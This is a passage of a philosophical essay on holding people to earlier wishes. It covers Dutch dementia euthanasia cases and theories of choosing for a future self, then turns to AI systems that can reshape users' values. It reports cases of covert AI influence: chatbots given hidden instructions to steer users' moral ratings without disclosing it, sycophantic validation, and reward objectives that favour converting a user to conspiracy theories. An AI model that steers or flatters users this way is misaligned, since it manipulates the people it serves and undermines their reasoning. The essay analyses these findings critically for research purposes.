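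A review committee found that the directive was too unclear to act on and that the doctor should have stopped when the patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and its appeal board reduced this to a warning. But the district court in The Hague found that she had acted with due care. It thought the patient's second directive would be pointless if it only allowed euthanasia at a moment the patient chose herself, since she could no longer choose by the time the directive was needed. The court also held that the doctor did not have to ask the patient whether she still wanted to die.

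The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that decision on 21 April and, in a second ruling, overturned the disciplinary warning. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that the criminal appeal was meant to clarify the law and could not affect the doctor. The court decided that a directive must specifically ask for euthanasia in advanced dementia, but that doctors may interpret its wording in light of the patient's other statements and circumstances. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and there is reason to consult two independent physicians instead of the usual one. If the patient might behave unpredictably, the doctor may give a sedative first.

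Dworkin would give a directive more power than the Dutch ruling does. Under the ruling, a doctor could not end Margo's life, because she isn't suffering. A patient's present behaviour can also block a request if it shows that her condition is not the one the directive describes. But once patients with advanced dementia can no longer form a will of their own, doctors need not automatically treat a statement like "not now" as withdrawing the request, though it still counts as evidence about how the patient is doing.

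Buijsen criticises the court for relying on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier and never mentioning fundamental rights, such as the right to life. He accepts that the court's interpretation may be correct but does not think the court has shown this. The directive itself is also a problem, because the patient replaced a fairly definite condition with "when I consider the time right", and nobody knows why. She may only have wanted more time, or she may have meant to leave the decision to her later self.

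Dutch doctors still rarely act on the directive of a patient with advanced dementia, although the court said they may. *No (true) right to die* counts six such cases in 2022, out of 8,720 physician-assisted deaths. Another 282 involved patients with dementia who were still competent to ask.

*Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 cases in which doctors considered acting on a directive. It drew on interviews with 29 doctors, other professionals and relatives, mostly held in the months around the ruling. Doctors performed euthanasia in seven of the cases, but only two of those patients had clearly lost capacity altogether. The doctors wanted the directive, the patient's present wishes and visible suffering all to support euthanasia, and participants thought it unjustifiable when they didn't. One wife described her husband's falls, incontinence and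 nights of shouting, and recalled that the doctor who refused the request had answered that he still danced. The sample is small, and doctors chose which cases to present, but the interviews suggest that in practice an earlier self has little power to secure euthanasia without some support from the later self.

### Choosing for the person one will become

The Russian and the Dutch woman also faced a decision before they changed. Three philosophers have proposed ways to make such decisions, and they disagree about how much a person should defer to the later self who will live with the result.

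Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) asks what is prudent when a choice will change the preferences by which we would judge it. Suppose you know that if you marry you will wish you were single, and if you stay single you will wish you were married. Bykvist argues that you should compare how you would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how you would feel about the life you didn't choose. Say that as a married person you would rate marriage at 4 out of 10 and single life at 6, while as a single person you would rate single life at 2 and marriage at 8. Only the 4 for marriage and the 2 for single life are ratings of a life you would be living, so on his view you should marry, even though you will then wish you were single.

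An obvious problem with this standard is that people can come to like almost anything. If a drug made prisoners love their cells enough, prison would count as a good choice. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued more generally that expecting to be glad of a decision can be a poor reason for making it. The theory is also about prudence, and the Russian's reason for wanting to give away his land is not his own benefit. The theory might correctly imply that he would have a happier middle age if he kept the estate, but he could accept this and still sign the document.

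L. A. Paul doubts that people can make the necessary comparison. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach us something we could not have imagined beforehand and change what we care about. Examples include fighting in a war, having a first child and gaining sight after a life of blindness. Before such an experience, we cannot assess our future values by imagining what it will be like to hold them. Paul suggests that we can still choose rationally by asking whether we want to discover who we would become.

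Paul, in *Whose Preferences?* (2020), applies this to dementia, following an argument by E. Walsh that the disease can itself be a transformative experience. Her example is Mrs Black, who asks in advance not to receive life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her family. Later she cannot recognise them, but is content and wants the treatment. No higher-order preference persists through the change to settle whether her earlier or later preference should take priority, and there is no neutral fact about what she really prefers. Paul concludes that families should not blame themselves if they cannot reconcile the two.

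Critics object that we can learn a lot about an experience from people who have had it, even if we cannot imagine it. Prospective parents can ask other parents, and someone with a family history of dementia may have watched it for years. *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (2020) also disputes how Walsh interprets both Paul and Dworkin. Paul's problem fits the Russian especially badly, because he has presumably met plenty of middle-aged landowners and wants to bind himself precisely because he knows what they value. He would gain little by asking whether he wants to discover what it is like to be one.

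Even if we know what our later selves will value, we still have to decide how much that should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that we should give some weight to the values of all our past, present and future selves. We should rate each option by each self's values, multiply each rating by the weight that self deserves, and add up the results. Suppose the Russian rates his two options out of 10 and remembers that as a boy he mildly preferred keeping the land.

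| Whose values | Give the land away | Keep the land | Weight when he is young | Weight in middle age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The young socialist | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The middle-aged landowner | 2 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the weights he uses when young, giving the land away scores (0.1 × 3) + (0.5 × 10) + (0.4 × 2) = 6.1, and keeping it scores 4.2. With the middle-aged weights, giving it away scores 4.5 and keeping it scores 6.0. I chose these weights so that each self counts its own opinions most heavily, which is natural, and this recreates the problem Strotz found in people who overvalue the near future. The plan changes because the weights change as the landowner ages. Fixed weights would avoid this, but he would then have to keep giving half the weight to opinions he now considers foolish.

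Pettigrew's method does not single out one correct set of weights. It also requires us to put different selves' ratings on one scale, and we have no obvious way to check that a young man's 10 means the same as an older man's. If the young man's passion makes his ratings worth twice as much, giving the land away scores higher even with the middle-aged weights, 7.5 to 6.0.

A deeper objection is that the young Russian thinks his later self will be wrong, so he does not see him as a relative with a fair claim on the estate. Giving a corrupted self 40 per cent of the say would mean giving that much weight to a mistake, but 40 per cent may be too little if the older man will know better. The right weight depends on how the change comes about, which the ratings alone do not show.

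### Losing values and revising them

The ethicist Karin Jongsma distinguishes losing values from choosing to change them. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to stop valuing running and value other things instead. Someone with dementia does not choose what to forget, so Jongsma thinks the values they have left should not take priority over the ones they held before.

Sergeant replies that people choose few of their values anyway. Their values come from parents, schools and chance meetings, and we respect those values because people affirm them as their own. He imagines Carl, who nursed his grandmother through dementia and therefore refuses in advance any life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family. A car crash then destroys his memories of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, he says they no longer seem important. Carl did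 not choose this change, but Sergeant thinks we clearly should respect it. Sergeant concludes that we should also respect the values Carl would affirm if Alzheimer's disease had taken the same memories. Someone close to Carl would then have to work out what he would want now if he could still make the decision.

The example shows that a change can deserve respect even if nobody chose it, but it is less convincing as an argument about dementia. After the crash, Carl's doctor can tell him about his grandmother, and he can consider his old reason and reject it. With advanced Alzheimer's disease, he may not remember the explanation long enough to consider it. Whether the change was chosen matters less here than whether the later self can still understand why the earlier one cared.

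When the later self can no longer understand the earlier self's reasons, the earlier self knows something the later one doesn't, much as Schelling's rescuer knows about the cold that the man freezing in the woods no longer feels. This is a reason to give a directive some authority. But the later self's happiness still has worth, and Margo's contentment is real whether or not she could follow an argument about it. When people change their values by learning, they remember their old reasons and have also learned something new, so enforcing the earlier decision would favour the judgement of the self that knew less.

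The Russian has lost no abilities, but Parfit says only that his ideals fade, which could happen in several ways. He may have grown used to good dinners and stopped thinking about the peasants. In that case he has learned nothing, and his wife has some reason to hold him to his plan. Or he may still want to help the peasants, but have seen neighbouring families lose donated land to moneylenders within a year. Then he is asking her to change only the means, and his younger self might have agreed. Or he may have read the critics of socialism carefully and come to think that the ideal itself was mistaken.

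That last possibility is the hardest for his wife. Her husband may no longer hold any part of the young man's aim, so she can't say that she is protecting something he still values. She would have to assess the arguments herself to know whether he has learned something from good ones or been corrupted by ones that merely flatter a rich man. The promise doesn't help her do that, because the young man told her to treat any loss of his ideals as the end of him and made no exception for finding out that he was wrong.

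## Which self's values should an AI serve when it can change them?

The Russian's wife had to judge her husband's change of heart, but she did not cause it. An AI assistant may hold a person to an earlier request after causing that person to stop agreeing with it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. So far this is an ordinary Ulysses contract, with the assistant in the role of the crew. But suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. The best policy under that objective is to calm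 her down and order the food. Alice ends up content and approves of the outcome, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### A decision process in which the person changes too

Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in (S), a set of actions (A), a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action (T), and a reward function (R) that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. R never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and define a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

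M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could reach. Each state θ, or "values" for short, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is now the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone with values θ gives to that step. They can also score steps that happen while they hold other values, as a sober man can judge what he does when drunk.

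A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ is used to score every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ, all the person's possible selves would accept it. If no such policy exists, the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Their simplest example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook.

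| Bob's values | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by Bob's original values is never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, but the best policy by his converted values is always to show them, even if he stops believing. The case is normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of values.

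A designer would still have to decide whether to use Bob's current values, his original ones or some others, even if a single reward function treated those values as one more fact about the world.

### Whose scores count?

Suppose an interaction has n steps, during which the person's values go from θ₀ to θₙ, and write r(θ, t) for the score that values θ give to step t. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have, including these four:

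| Objective | Total to maximise | Who does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The person as they were at the start |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₙ, t) | The person as they are at the end |
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person as they are at each step |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) | One set of values that the designer considers correct |

Initial reward is roughly what the young Russian asked of his wife. It protects Bob if he starts with his original outlook. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one. If he changed his mind by chance, the AI would influence him to change it back, whatever he then wanted. Asking him about his values again from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may repeat his old answer.

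Serving the person's original values, or "initial reward", doesn't guarantee that the AI leaves those values alone either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, but living as a poet makes him hate being one. The AI has changed his values, yet it should disregard the new ones and keep encouraging him if it is still serving his original values.

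Final reward makes retrospective endorsement the AI's goal. This has some appeal, since people often understand what they want better afterwards, but the AI can also change the values they use when they look back. In Bob's case, it can do this in one step. If the AI does nothing, he keeps his original values and scores that step 10. If it shows him the theories, he is converted and scores it 100, so final reward favors showing him the theories. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the common method of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can win their approval by flattering them or hiding information, as well as by being good.

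Real-time reward scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Over three steps, never showing Bob the theories gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Always showing them gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he objects only at the first step. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, since users click on what they want at the time.

A system with a shorter planning horizon would leave Bob alone. But if it counts only the next step, its best option can be clickbait, which gets a click now and makes the user distrust the system later. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases where a change of values is irreversible, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if the average real-time score afterward is higher than anything the AI could achieve without it.

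A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Bob's scores are right, converting him is best. That assumes a score of 100 means the same for original Bob as for converted Bob, which is also a difficulty for Pettigrew's method. Original Bob could ask for a much larger penalty to cover all the later steps, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the escalation would never end.

Real-time reward can even favour a policy that every self opposes. Suppose a person scores the AI's inaction 5 and its influence 0 before their values change, and 25 and 20 afterwards. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence earns more because the changed self gives both options higher scores.

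Privileged reward avoids some of these problems if the designer picks the right values. Carroll and colleagues give Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example. People might never reach their extrapolated values, and someone still has to say what those are. As in Derek's case, pursuing one set of values can also lead the person away from it.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that does not require anyone to choose between selves. Write EU(θ, π) for the expected total that values θ give to policy π, and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

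EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, π₀) for every θ in Θ.

To pass, a policy must be no worse than inaction by every set of values the person could reach. If several policies pass, the AI rules out any policy for which another passing policy is at least as good by every set of values and better by at least one. This test can permit a good deal of influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up. But staying undecided is worst by Taylor's current values and by those Taylor would have in either career, so the AI may encourage either choice. For Bob, though, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

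### Ruth's three options

Suppose Ruth has three options in January. She can skip the year of reflection, reflect and follow whatever values she ends up with, or reflect but act within limits that protect what she cares about now, such as her ties to her children. Reflection will change her values in the same way with or without the limits. The scores are invented. Judged by her January values, not reflecting and reflecting within limits are equally good.

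| Scored by | Do not reflect | Reflect and follow the new values | Reflect but act within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's old values | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Ruth's new values | 4 | 12 | 6 |

Initial reward uses only the top row. It rules out following the new values and leaves a tie between the other two options, so an AI with this objective might never start the conversation.

Final reward scores each option by the values Ruth would have at the end of it. If she does not reflect, she keeps her old values and the score is 10. Following the new values scores 12, and acting within limits scores 6. So she should reflect and do whatever she then thinks right, as a commitment to accept the outcome of reflection would also require.

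Under the unanimous rule, an option passes only if it scores at least as high as not reflecting in every row. Following the new values fails because it scores 2 in the top row, where not reflecting scores 10. Acting within limits passes because it ties not reflecting in the top row, 10 to 10, and scores higher in the bottom row, 6 to 4. That higher score also rules out not reflecting, so acting within limits is the only option left.

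A change of units can affect final reward and the unanimous rule differently. If we halve every score in the bottom row, Ruth's new values still rank the options the same way, and acting within limits still wins under the unanimous rule. But under final reward, not reflecting now wins with 10, against 6 for following the new values and 3 for acting within limits, even though nothing about Ruth has changed.

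The unanimous rule also has a weakness. If reflecting within limits scored 9.9 instead of 10 by Ruth's old values, it would fail too, however much better it was by her new values. A commitment to limit change therefore satisfies the rule only if the limits protect everything the earlier self would miss.

Real-time reward depends on how long Ruth lives with the result. If the scores are yearly and her values change at the end of the first year, not reflecting earns 10 a year, while following the new values earns 2 in the first year and 12 in each later one. The totals are equal at 50 after five years, and following the new values is ahead from the sixth year. A designer would therefore advise Ruth against this option when counting four years but recommend it when counting ten.

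The scores also leave out how Ruth's values would change, which she may care about in January. She might be willing to follow values she now dislikes if she reached them through good arguments, but not if flattery produced them. Carroll and colleagues point out that their model can't directly score a change from one set of values to another. A preference about how one's values change can only show up indirectly, in scores for what the AI does. We therefore can't tell from the 2 in the top row whether Ruth objects to the values she might end up with or to the way she might acquire them.

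The meaning of "do not reflect" is also unclear. In Bob's case, doing nothing always returns him to his original outlook, but Ruth's values may change over the year even without an AI, because she reads, talks to friends and watches her children grow up. A fair comparison would need to estimate how they would change. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective based on the values people would have developed without the AI, but an AI following it could not deliberately help someone improve on those values.

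### The same numbers, two stories

Imagine a planter in eighteenth-century Virginia who has a chance to hear abolitionists speak. He can stay away, he can listen and then free the people he enslaves, or he can listen after arranging for his brother to stop him from freeing anyone. By his old values, these options score 10, 2 and 10. As an abolitionist, he would score them 4, 12 and 6, with the third above the first because he could at least speak against slavery.

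A hypothetical student is invited to a cult. She can stay away, join and give it her savings, or attend after asking her parents to lock up the savings. She would score these options 10, 2 and 10 by her current values, and 4, 12 and 6 as a convert.

Final reward favours freeing the enslaved people and giving the cult the money, while the unanimous rule favours doing neither. Most of us would want the planter to follow his new values and the student to keep her old ones, but no rule based on these numbers alone can produce both results.

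The planter's table also lists only his own values. It has no row for the people he enslaves, so they get no veto under a rule that gives one to each of his possible selves. Moral reflection is often about what we owe to others, and a proposal can be acceptable to every self a person might become and still be terrible for somebody else.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point about structure by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants them even at times when she would object. The possible states, actions and scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would let the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues allow that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, but their argument holds as long as the right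 answers for the two cases might differ.

One could object that these models leave out too much and should record everything relevant, such as whether the cult lied. Carroll and colleagues reply that collecting all of this and expressing it as scores will be very hard in practice. Even if we could record the lies, we would still have to decide for ourselves that lying counts against a change of values.

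### What makes influence legitimate?

Much of the difference between the abolitionists and the cult is in how they change people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons and evidence. If the abolitionists show the planter honest testimony about slavery, they are persuading him. If the cult keeps the student exhausted and away from her friends until she agrees, it is manipulating her, even if she later rates her new life a 12.

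This helps with clear cases, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. The AI's action alone may not show whether its influence is legitimate. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI tells someone to stand up. This is probably helpful if the AI does it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploitative if the main reason is to meet an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. Ruth would therefore want to know who built her AI and what they gain from her conclusions, as well as whether its arguments are good.

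Another test is whether the person can still change their mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI has induced from supporting a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. On this view, people must be able to refuse, leave and revise their aims. A cult that punishes doubt fails the test. But passing the test does not show that the change was good, because a person who is free to reconsider may never see a reason to.

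*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses what developers should do when people's moral preferences change while an AI is learning them. It suggests that the AI should follow "legitimate" changes, such as when a person's later choices reflect better-formed preferences, and might ignore "illegitimate" ones, such as when the person has stopped considering all the information. Developers could reweight the data to account for legitimate changes and use methods that tolerate noise to handle random variation, but they would first have to know which kind of change they were looking at.

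### Rules for the path as well as the result

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build some of these ideas into a formal model. They think the unanimous rule is too cautious because it would often recommend doing nothing, and because AI systems cannot avoid influencing people anyway. In their model, the AI has to estimate a person's well-being and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints.

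The constraint closest to final reward is reflective endorsement. It requires D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's values at the end, D measures how much the person, by those values, would have preferred some readily available alternative, and ε is a tolerance the designer chooses. If we measure D in Ruth's case by how far an option falls short of the best one, by the values she would end with, then D is 10 − 10 = 0 for not reflecting, 12 − 12 = 0 for following her new values, and 12 − 6 = 6 for acting within limits. A tolerance below 6 would exclude acting within limits, which is the option the unanimous rule selects, because December Ruth resents the limits.

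The other four constraints can block changes that the person would approve of afterwards:

- Bounded influence caps how far and how fast the person's values may move away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not, on average, increase.
- Inner coherence limits conflict between short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
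- Empowerment tells the AI to preserve the person's future options when it is unsure what they want.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish the planter's case from the student's if the abolitionists tell the truth and the cult relies on false claims. But Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual error, not moral disagreement, so a recruiter who used carefully chosen facts and a bad moral argument might still meet that standard.

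Bounded influence rules out some of these cases, but it can also rule out good ones. A single evening with the abolitionists might change the planter's values faster than any reasonable cap would allow. In Ruth's case, the cap does not distinguish between following her new values and acting within limits, since her values change equally in both. It would permit both unless it were tight enough to rule out reflection altogether.

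The baseline matters here too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and what a human tutor would do in education. If we think of Ruth's AI as a tutor, she can change a great deal before the AI exceeds its allowance. Kanwal and Tran also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing values reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. The planter is such a case, but a designer has to recognise this before choosing the baseline.

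Kanwal and Tran therefore assume that a change is legitimate if the person endorses it at the end and it respects the other constraints. They describe the constraints as one possible set, and acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements takes further moral commitments. Their model can include those commitments, but someone else has to choose the tolerances, the baseline and the measures of conflict and error.

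### An AI that holds people back

So far the main worry has been that an AI will change people too much. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model an AI that changes them too little. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that learns that person's values from past behaviour, while the values that suit their society shift, either gradually or in sudden shocks.

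For one person and one assistant, the simplified equations are

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the values that would best suit present conditions. Learning from experience moves V towards E at rate w. The assistant pulls V towards M with strength α and updates M at rate λ. Because M is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls the person towards values they used to hold.

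If E moves at a steady speed, the person ends up behind it by that speed times (α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and a speed of 0.002 per step, the gap is 0.08. It would be 0.04 without the assistant's pull (α = 0) and 0.24 with α = 0.5. In this model, any fixed pull above zero widens the gap, and a stronger pull widens it more. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to Pettigrew's theory, because the assistant gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

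The person may not notice the problem. In the simulation, people use their assistant more when its picture of their values matches the ones they hold now. If the picture and the values fall behind together, they still match closely, and people keep trusting the assistant. Flattery makes this worse by hiding any remaining mismatch.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant weaken its pull when the person's values are far from E, and update its model faster. This works in their simulations, where E is part of the program. A real assistant would need a substitute for E, and whether a substitute is good depends on which changes in society people ought to follow.

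The model assumes that E marks the right direction. If a society begins to abandon human rights, E moves with it, and someone who keeps their old values counts as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a strong attachment to past values might protect people then, and that their model cannot distinguish harmful shifts from beneficial ones. If the planter and his grandson were each moving with their times, an assistant that delayed the planter's conversion to abolitionism would count as holding him back, and so would one that delayed the grandson's return to defending slavery.

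## How far does talking with AI change people's moral judgements?

In the formal models in the previous section, an AI can shift people's values, and experimenters have begun to measure by how much. Their results mean little unless we know how much moral judgements change without that influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, including six that appeared twice, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The same six were repeated in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time.

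Participants answered most consistently when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and much less consistently when the facts were more mixed. People who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Some participants also relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, but their choices alone can't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting tired.

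### A chatbot with instructions to push

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again.

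In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had hidden instructions to shift the participant's rating. It pushed for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot made small talk, for instance about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the scenarios again 14 to 16 days later. The table gives average ratings for the 26 of them the chatbot had pushed in both directions.

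| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot pushed all 47 people towards leniency at least once, and in this larger group the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. These changes are noticeable for five minutes of conversation, but people who had condemned an act still thought it quite wrong. Their opinions about punishment shifted modestly overall right after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later.

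The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Ratings vary from one occasion to the next, as the kidney choices did. Someone who rates an act 3 has probably been a little more lenient than usual, so their next rating will tend to be higher even without the chatbot, and the reverse is true of high ratings. This regression to the mean would look just like successful persuasion here. The flat line for small talk does not rule it out, because that line averages people who started high with people who started low, and their shifts towards the middle would cancel out.

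Teng and colleagues test for regression to the mean by splitting the small-talk scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, then comparing each group with the scenarios that started on the same side and that the chatbot pushed. Over the five minutes, ratings moved only where the chatbot had pushed, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect.

The two-week result is less secure. Over that time, the high ratings in the small-talk condition fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the conditions also narrowed, so part of the drop would probably have happened without the chatbot. The comparison in the other direction involves only about twenty people and is not significant.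 Teng and colleagues also say that the effects strengthened over time, but this relies on standardised effect sizes, and the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

We also do not know what five minutes of balanced discussion would have done, because the neutral chatbot never discussed the scenarios. Balanced discussion might have moved extreme ratings towards the middle too. Choosing the direction of the push at random for every scenario would have helped to separate the effect of the push from the effect of discussion itself.

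### Two chatbots with opposite moral theories

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did randomly assign people to one of two chatbots they had built. One reasons from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with their chatbot and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

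The researchers measured each leaning separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a better overall result. In the other ten it does not, so both theories reject it. If c is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm does not pay, and i is the share they reject when it does, then

U = c − i

D = i / (1 − U)

U measures utilitarian leaning and D measures deontological leaning. Someone who rejects nine of ten acts in the first case and five of ten in the second has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

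Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by roughly two fifths and the second by a quarter, although Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. Only the deontological decline was statistically significant. Regression to the mean cannot explain the differences between the groups, because they started out similar.

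Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered their earlier decisions. A second experiment asked 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot had a stronger deontological leaning, which was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the policies. These included abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty, so the pattern looks more like reluctance to approve anything new than a move to the left or right. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

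These policy results estimate an indirect effect, in which the chatbot changes a person's moral leaning and that leaning changes their views on policy. The experimenters assigned the chatbots at random but not the leanings, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that people's judgements about the dilemmas shifted. Still, it raises the possibility that conversations about invented emergencies could affect how someone votes on abortion.

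### Do people notice, and does it help?

Teng and colleagues believe that their participants did not realise what the chatbot was doing. Their evidence is that people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because we can like a salesman and still know that he is selling something. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was designed to do would have been a better test.

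The chatbot's instructions do make it plausible that many people didn't notice the push. It was instructed to act as a neutral, empathetic ethics coach, ask for the user's reasons, offer comparisons, end each turn with an open question and never reveal which way it was steering. An honest coach would behave in much the same way. The bias was in what the chatbot brought up. It raised foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives when steering towards a stricter rating, and motives and pressure when steering towards a more lenient one. Ruth would have to notice which considerations never came up, because she could not detect the bias from the tone of her conversations.

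Warning people in advance that an AI may flatter them seems to do little to limit its influence on their moral judgements. Earlier experiments found that sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong, makes people less willing to repair a conflict. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner throughout saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw one that also said this can harm relationships. Both banners slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but neither measurably reduced people's belief that they were in the right or made them more willing to apologise or make amends.

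A small benefit remains possible. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about, and their estimates for people's sense of being in the right do not exclude an effect of about 0.2. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a paper discussed below, cites similar findings that most users of writing assistants biased towards one side of a debate were unaware of the influence, and that warnings did not reduce it.

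People may find it easier to resist an AI that openly disagrees with them. In interviews quoted in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant who had talked with a reasoning model agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. But another, when an AI gave the opposite answer to theirs, reread the question and decided that their own answer was more moral.

### Moral verdicts in everyday use

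Outside the laboratory, people often ask AI to influence their judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the AI was distorting users' picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. They count a value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's values, the deeper principles that guide them across situations. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks with an AI about a building project and, without realising it, comes under pressure to put economic needs first.

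Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's deeper values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, which exists when users hand moral judgements over to the AI. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale.

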